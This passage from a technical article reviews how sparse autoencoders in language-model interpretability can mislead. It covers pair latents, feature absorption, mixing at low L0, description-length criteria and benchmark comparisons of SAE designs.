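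The choice of masks also affects what researchers conclude about a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction by training new importances for it. With the importances as masks, they found a circuit of six subcomponents, which raised the probability to 0.895. Random masks raised it further, to 0.969, but adversarial masks lowered it to below 0.0005. When they included adversarial masks in the search, the circuit grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability under adversarial masks was 0.443.

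## Whether a low count of active parts means a simpler account

JumpReLU, TopK and causal importances stop training from lowering a penalty by making numbers smaller. This makes a decomposition easier to understand only if a low count of active parts indicates a simple account, which it often doesn't. An SAE can also lower the count by giving common combinations of features their own latents, or by leaving general latents inactive on some inputs where they apply. If the count is set too low, the SAE mixes correlated features. None of these failures is a form of rescaling, so fixing rescaling doesn't remove them.

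The case for the repairs depends on three claims:

- A penalty that rescaling can't lower tracks the number of active parts.
- Fewer active parts make a shorter description.
- A shorter description names the parts the network really uses.

### Penalties and counts

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs control the number of active latents, but a penalty doesn't necessarily do so just because rescaling can't lower it. For example, rescaling can't lower an L1 penalty weighted by decoder length, but that penalty measures the total length of the vectors that latents contribute, not the number of active latents. One latent that contributes a vector of length 10 adds 10 to the penalty, while three latents that each contribute a vector of length 3 add only 9, so the penalty favours the three.

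Even when the penalty is a count, doubling its coefficient may hardly change L0. *Sparse but Wrong* reports JumpReLU experiments on synthetic data with an average of 11 active features per input. L0 stayed close to 11, the correct value, over a wide range of coefficients.

### A latent for a common pair

Suppose two features each have a strength of 1 and their directions are at right angles. If an SAE has one unit-norm latent for each feature, both latents fire when the features occur together, so L0 and L1 are both 2. A third unit-norm latent that points halfway between them can reconstruct the pair exactly by itself, with an activation of √2. This lowers L0 to 1 and L1 to about 1.41.

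For this to work, the original latents have to stay off when the pair occurs. If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two features, the following encoder does this:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f₃ = ReLU(√2 (x₁ + x₂ − 1))

The dictionary now has three entries for two features, and the first latent no longer means "feature 1" but "feature 1 without feature 2".

Till (2024) made this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, and added that latents for common pairs can displace latents for rare features. Suppose the SAE has room for only three latents, and a third feature of strength 1 sometimes occurs alone. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.2, using the third latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.107 each time the pair occurs, but raises it by 0.81 each time the third feature occurs. If the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as the third feature, the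 SAE has a lower loss when it uses the latent for the pair.

Till thinks this may explain feature splitting, where a latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose split into latents for different branches of mathematics. They suggested that the model's features might be even more specific. Till suggests instead that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that the SAE learns the combinations. We can't tell from splitting alone which explanation is right.

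A 2024 forum post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested Till's argument. Each input paired one of two features from one set with one of two from another, like a colour with a shape. The SAEs had an L1 penalty and unit-norm decoder vectors, so they couldn't lower the penalty by rescaling. They mostly learned the four pairs instead of the four individual features, even when the learning rate and penalty coefficient varied by a factor of 100. Some still learned pairs when 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. Till had proposed an extra penalty on overlap between decoder vectors, but it didn't help in this model.

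The test is unusually favourable to combinations, because there are only as many of them as there are features. Ten features in each set would give 20 features and 100 combinations, and each combination would be much rarer. According to the post, SAEs will probably learn the true features in such cases, though the pairs may be the more natural units when every input contains one.

### Counting bits instead of latents

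Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that description length gives a better verdict on pair latents than L0 does. If a latent fires on a fraction p of inputs, the average number of bits needed to state whether it fires is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose two features each occur on a fraction p of inputs and occur together on a fraction q. Encoding which latents are active takes 2H(p) bits with one latent per feature, where H is the binary entropy. Adding a third latent that replaces the other two when both features occur changes this to 2H(p − q) + H(q) bits. The third latent always lowers the average L0 by q, but it doesn't always save bits.

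| Each feature occurs on | Both occur on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |
| 1% | 0.01% (chance) | 0.0200 | 0.0199 | 0.1616 | 0.1617 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.0190 | 0.1616 | 0.1596 |

When the features are independent, the pair latent makes the description longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that minimising description length prevents this kind of splitting unless the correlation is large. But for rare features, even a small correlation can be enough. In the last row the correlation is only 0.09, and the pair latent still saves bits.

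Description length also grows with the size of the dictionary, since latents in a larger one take more bits to identify, but it grows slowly. In the GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, each active latent takes about 21.6 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to each, so the total description length still falls if L0 drops from 65 to 62. The bits needed to send the decoder hardly matter, because the sender sends it only once for the whole dataset.

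Choosing the SAE with the shortest description does rule out extreme solutions. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the narrowest had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes. The result is sensible, but it comes from one simple dataset and a judgement by eye. The method also needs SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it can't choose L0 for an SAE of a given width, as *Sparse but Wrong* points out.

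### Feature absorption

A latent for a pair of features normally needs an extra dictionary entry, but not when one feature implies the other, as "bird" implies "animal". The SAE can then use one latent for birds, which also carries the "animal" direction, and another for animals that aren't birds. At most one of the two fires on any input, and the reconstruction is exact. This is called feature absorption, and *A is for Absorption* proves that it lowers the loss of an SAE with a sparsity penalty.

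The paper also demonstrates the effect on synthetic data with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an L1 SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present on 25%. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent came to represent both features' directions.

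Counting bits doesn't prevent this. At these frequencies, encoding two accurate latents takes 1.098 bits per input and encoding the absorbed version takes 1.008, so the shorter description has the misleading parts. A different code could reverse the result. If the sender first states whether the common feature is present, and only then, if it is, whether the rarer one is too, the accurate latents take 0.992 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose SAEs with tree-shaped dictionaries that could use such a code, but the standard calculation counts the bits for each latent separately.

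The researchers looked for absorption in language models using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. They compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no false alarms and no misses). But it didn't fire on "short", and a latent for that specific word fired instead.

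The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Turning it off affected the model's choice of letter far more than turning off any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe direction, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information in this latent.

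Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs and fewer L1 and TopK SAEs. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test only counts cases where the main latents are completely off and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces a hierarchical design, still uses the first-letter test.

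Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but not by correcting magnitudes. Where absorption remains, an analyst can't assume that a concept is absent because its latent is off. This is a serious problem when using a latent to detect deception, for example.

### Too few active latents

SAEs can also learn the wrong directions because their L0 is too low. Suppose only one latent may fire at a time. The feature it should represent occurs alone in 80% of cases and together with an equally strong, orthogonal feature in the other 20%. If the latent points exactly along its own feature, the average squared error is 0.2. Turning it 13° toward the other feature lowers the error to 0.153, as long as the activations adjust, but the latent then represents a mixture of the two features.

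*Sparse but Wrong* found the same effect in BatchTopK SAEs, which have no size penalty. One experiment used five features, with two active on average. The SAE started with the correct dictionary and an L0 of 1.8, but during training four of its latents mixed in part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with the features they represented. When the correlation was negative, they mixed in a negative amount of it.

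In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, SAEs trained at that L0 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. A researcher who compared the two by accuracy at equal sparsity, as most papers on SAE designs do, would reject the correct one. Too high an L0 also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct. Lowering L0 to 11 during training gave the right features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong.

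The right L0 for a language model is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it from the average overlap between decoder vectors, which should rise when latents mix features. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and latents were best at identifying known concepts near that point. JumpReLU SAEs showed the same pattern at low L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the optimum, because it was almost flat over a wide range on one Gemma layer.

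There may also be no single correct list of features to recover. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that SAEs can find a unique and complete set of basic features. Weight decompositions have similar problems, since one component can do two unrelated jobs. VPD discourages this by penalizing how often each component is used.

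### Human ratings

If the repairs led to simpler accounts, people should find the resulting latents easier to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this for Gated SAEs. Twelve sets of ratings, five for Pythia-2.8B and seven for Gemma-7B, covered 342 latents, half of them from standard SAEs. Raters saw the latents in random order without knowing which design they came from. They judged whether each latent was interpretable, mainly from the text that activated it most strongly. "No" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2.

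Gated latents scored 0.13 higher than standard ones on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The one-sided test gave p = 0.060, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated latents are at least comparable to standard ones but can't say that they are better. The result is consistent with a small improvement or none, and it provides little evidence about shrinkage itself, because subtracting a constant from a latent's activations doesn't change which texts activate it most.

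### Comparisons on practical tasks

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE designs on eight measures, using more than 200 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty preserved the model's predictions least well. They also did worst on absorption and on three tests of how well an SAE separates concepts. In one of these tests, researchers take a classifier that relies on gender as well as profession and try to remove the gender information by turning off a few latents.

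This is the best evidence that newer designs improve more than just reconstruction. But L1 SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 were the best at identifying a concept from a single latent, and L1 SAEs did about as well as the others at removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model.

Among the designs that reduce shrinkage, accuracy didn't predict usefulness. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately. Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs trained with p-annealing but had more absorption. Larger dictionaries increased absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The largest gains on these tests therefore came from changing how the dictionary represents general and specific features, which is a separate problem from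 shrinkage.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, lower than the estimate in *Sparse but Wrong*. On two of their tests of concept separation, values above 400 worked best, so the best count depends on the task. The results also depend on the model, since the Matryoshka advantage in removing gender information didn't appear on Pythia-160M. On several tasks, methods that don't use SAEs outperformed every SAE.

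### Tests of causal effect

Bal, whose refitting test measured shrinkage in an L1 SAE, also tested whether latents that point in the right direction do what their labels suggest. For each of the 22 well-represented features in the synthetic model, Bal found the latent with the closest direction, ignoring sign, then turned it off on inputs that contained only that feature and measured the effect on the model's output. This test used two TopK SAEs, so it doesn't show whether removing shrinkage makes latents more causally accurate.

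In the first run, 2 of the 22 matched latents in the better SAE (k = 4) never fired for their feature, compared with 17 of 22 in the worse one (k = 13). Bal's abstract describes these 17 as passing the usual test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.9, but only one of them did. When Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter control of the computation, 18 matches in the worse SAE passed the test, and 3 of those never fired. The better SAE again had 2 of 22, so only the lower rate was reproduced.

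Both of those latents had a cosine above 0.999 with their feature. In each case, the synthetic model stored two features in opposite directions, and one latent was the closest match for both. SAE activations can't be negative, so the latent fired for only one of the two. Turning it off had no effect on the second feature, but adding it with a negative sign changed that feature 310 times as much as the average other feature in one case and 203 times as much in the other. The latent therefore can't detect the second feature, though it works well for steering it. The matching keeps only one latent per feature, so it would miss another latent that fires for the second feature.

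Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2. Only 7 had a latent whose cosine with the concept direction was at least 0.5, and for one of those 7, the latent never fired when the concept was present. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. The concept directions were also rough, since each came from only eight prompts with the concept and eight without it.

### Uses for accurate magnitudes

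Accurate magnitudes are still useful, even if they don't make an account simpler. For example, an input might have three active latents under an L1 penalty with λ = 1. Two of the latents have a cosine of −0.5 with each other and should each have an activation of 2. The third is at right angles to both and should have an activation of 1.6. Shrinkage lowers the first two to 1 and the third to 1.1, so the latent that should be weakest has the largest activation.

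Thresholds become unreliable for the same reason. Each overlapping latent has an activation of 1.5 when it is active alone and 1 when they are active together, although its true value is 2 both times. A threshold of 1.25 would detect it only when it is active alone. A lower threshold would catch both cases but also let through weaker activations elsewhere.

Interventions also depend on magnitudes. When researchers turn off a latent, they often add the SAE's reconstruction error back in to keep the rest of the activation vector unchanged. If a latent's activation is 0.5 when it should be 1, the missing half is part of that error, so turning the latent off leaves half of the feature in place. Setting the latent to its usual recorded strength would steer the model only half as much as intended. Correcting the magnitudes fixes both problems, but steering also needs the right direction. *Sparse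 but Wrong* suggests that low-L0 latents often steer poorly because each one changes several correlated features at once.
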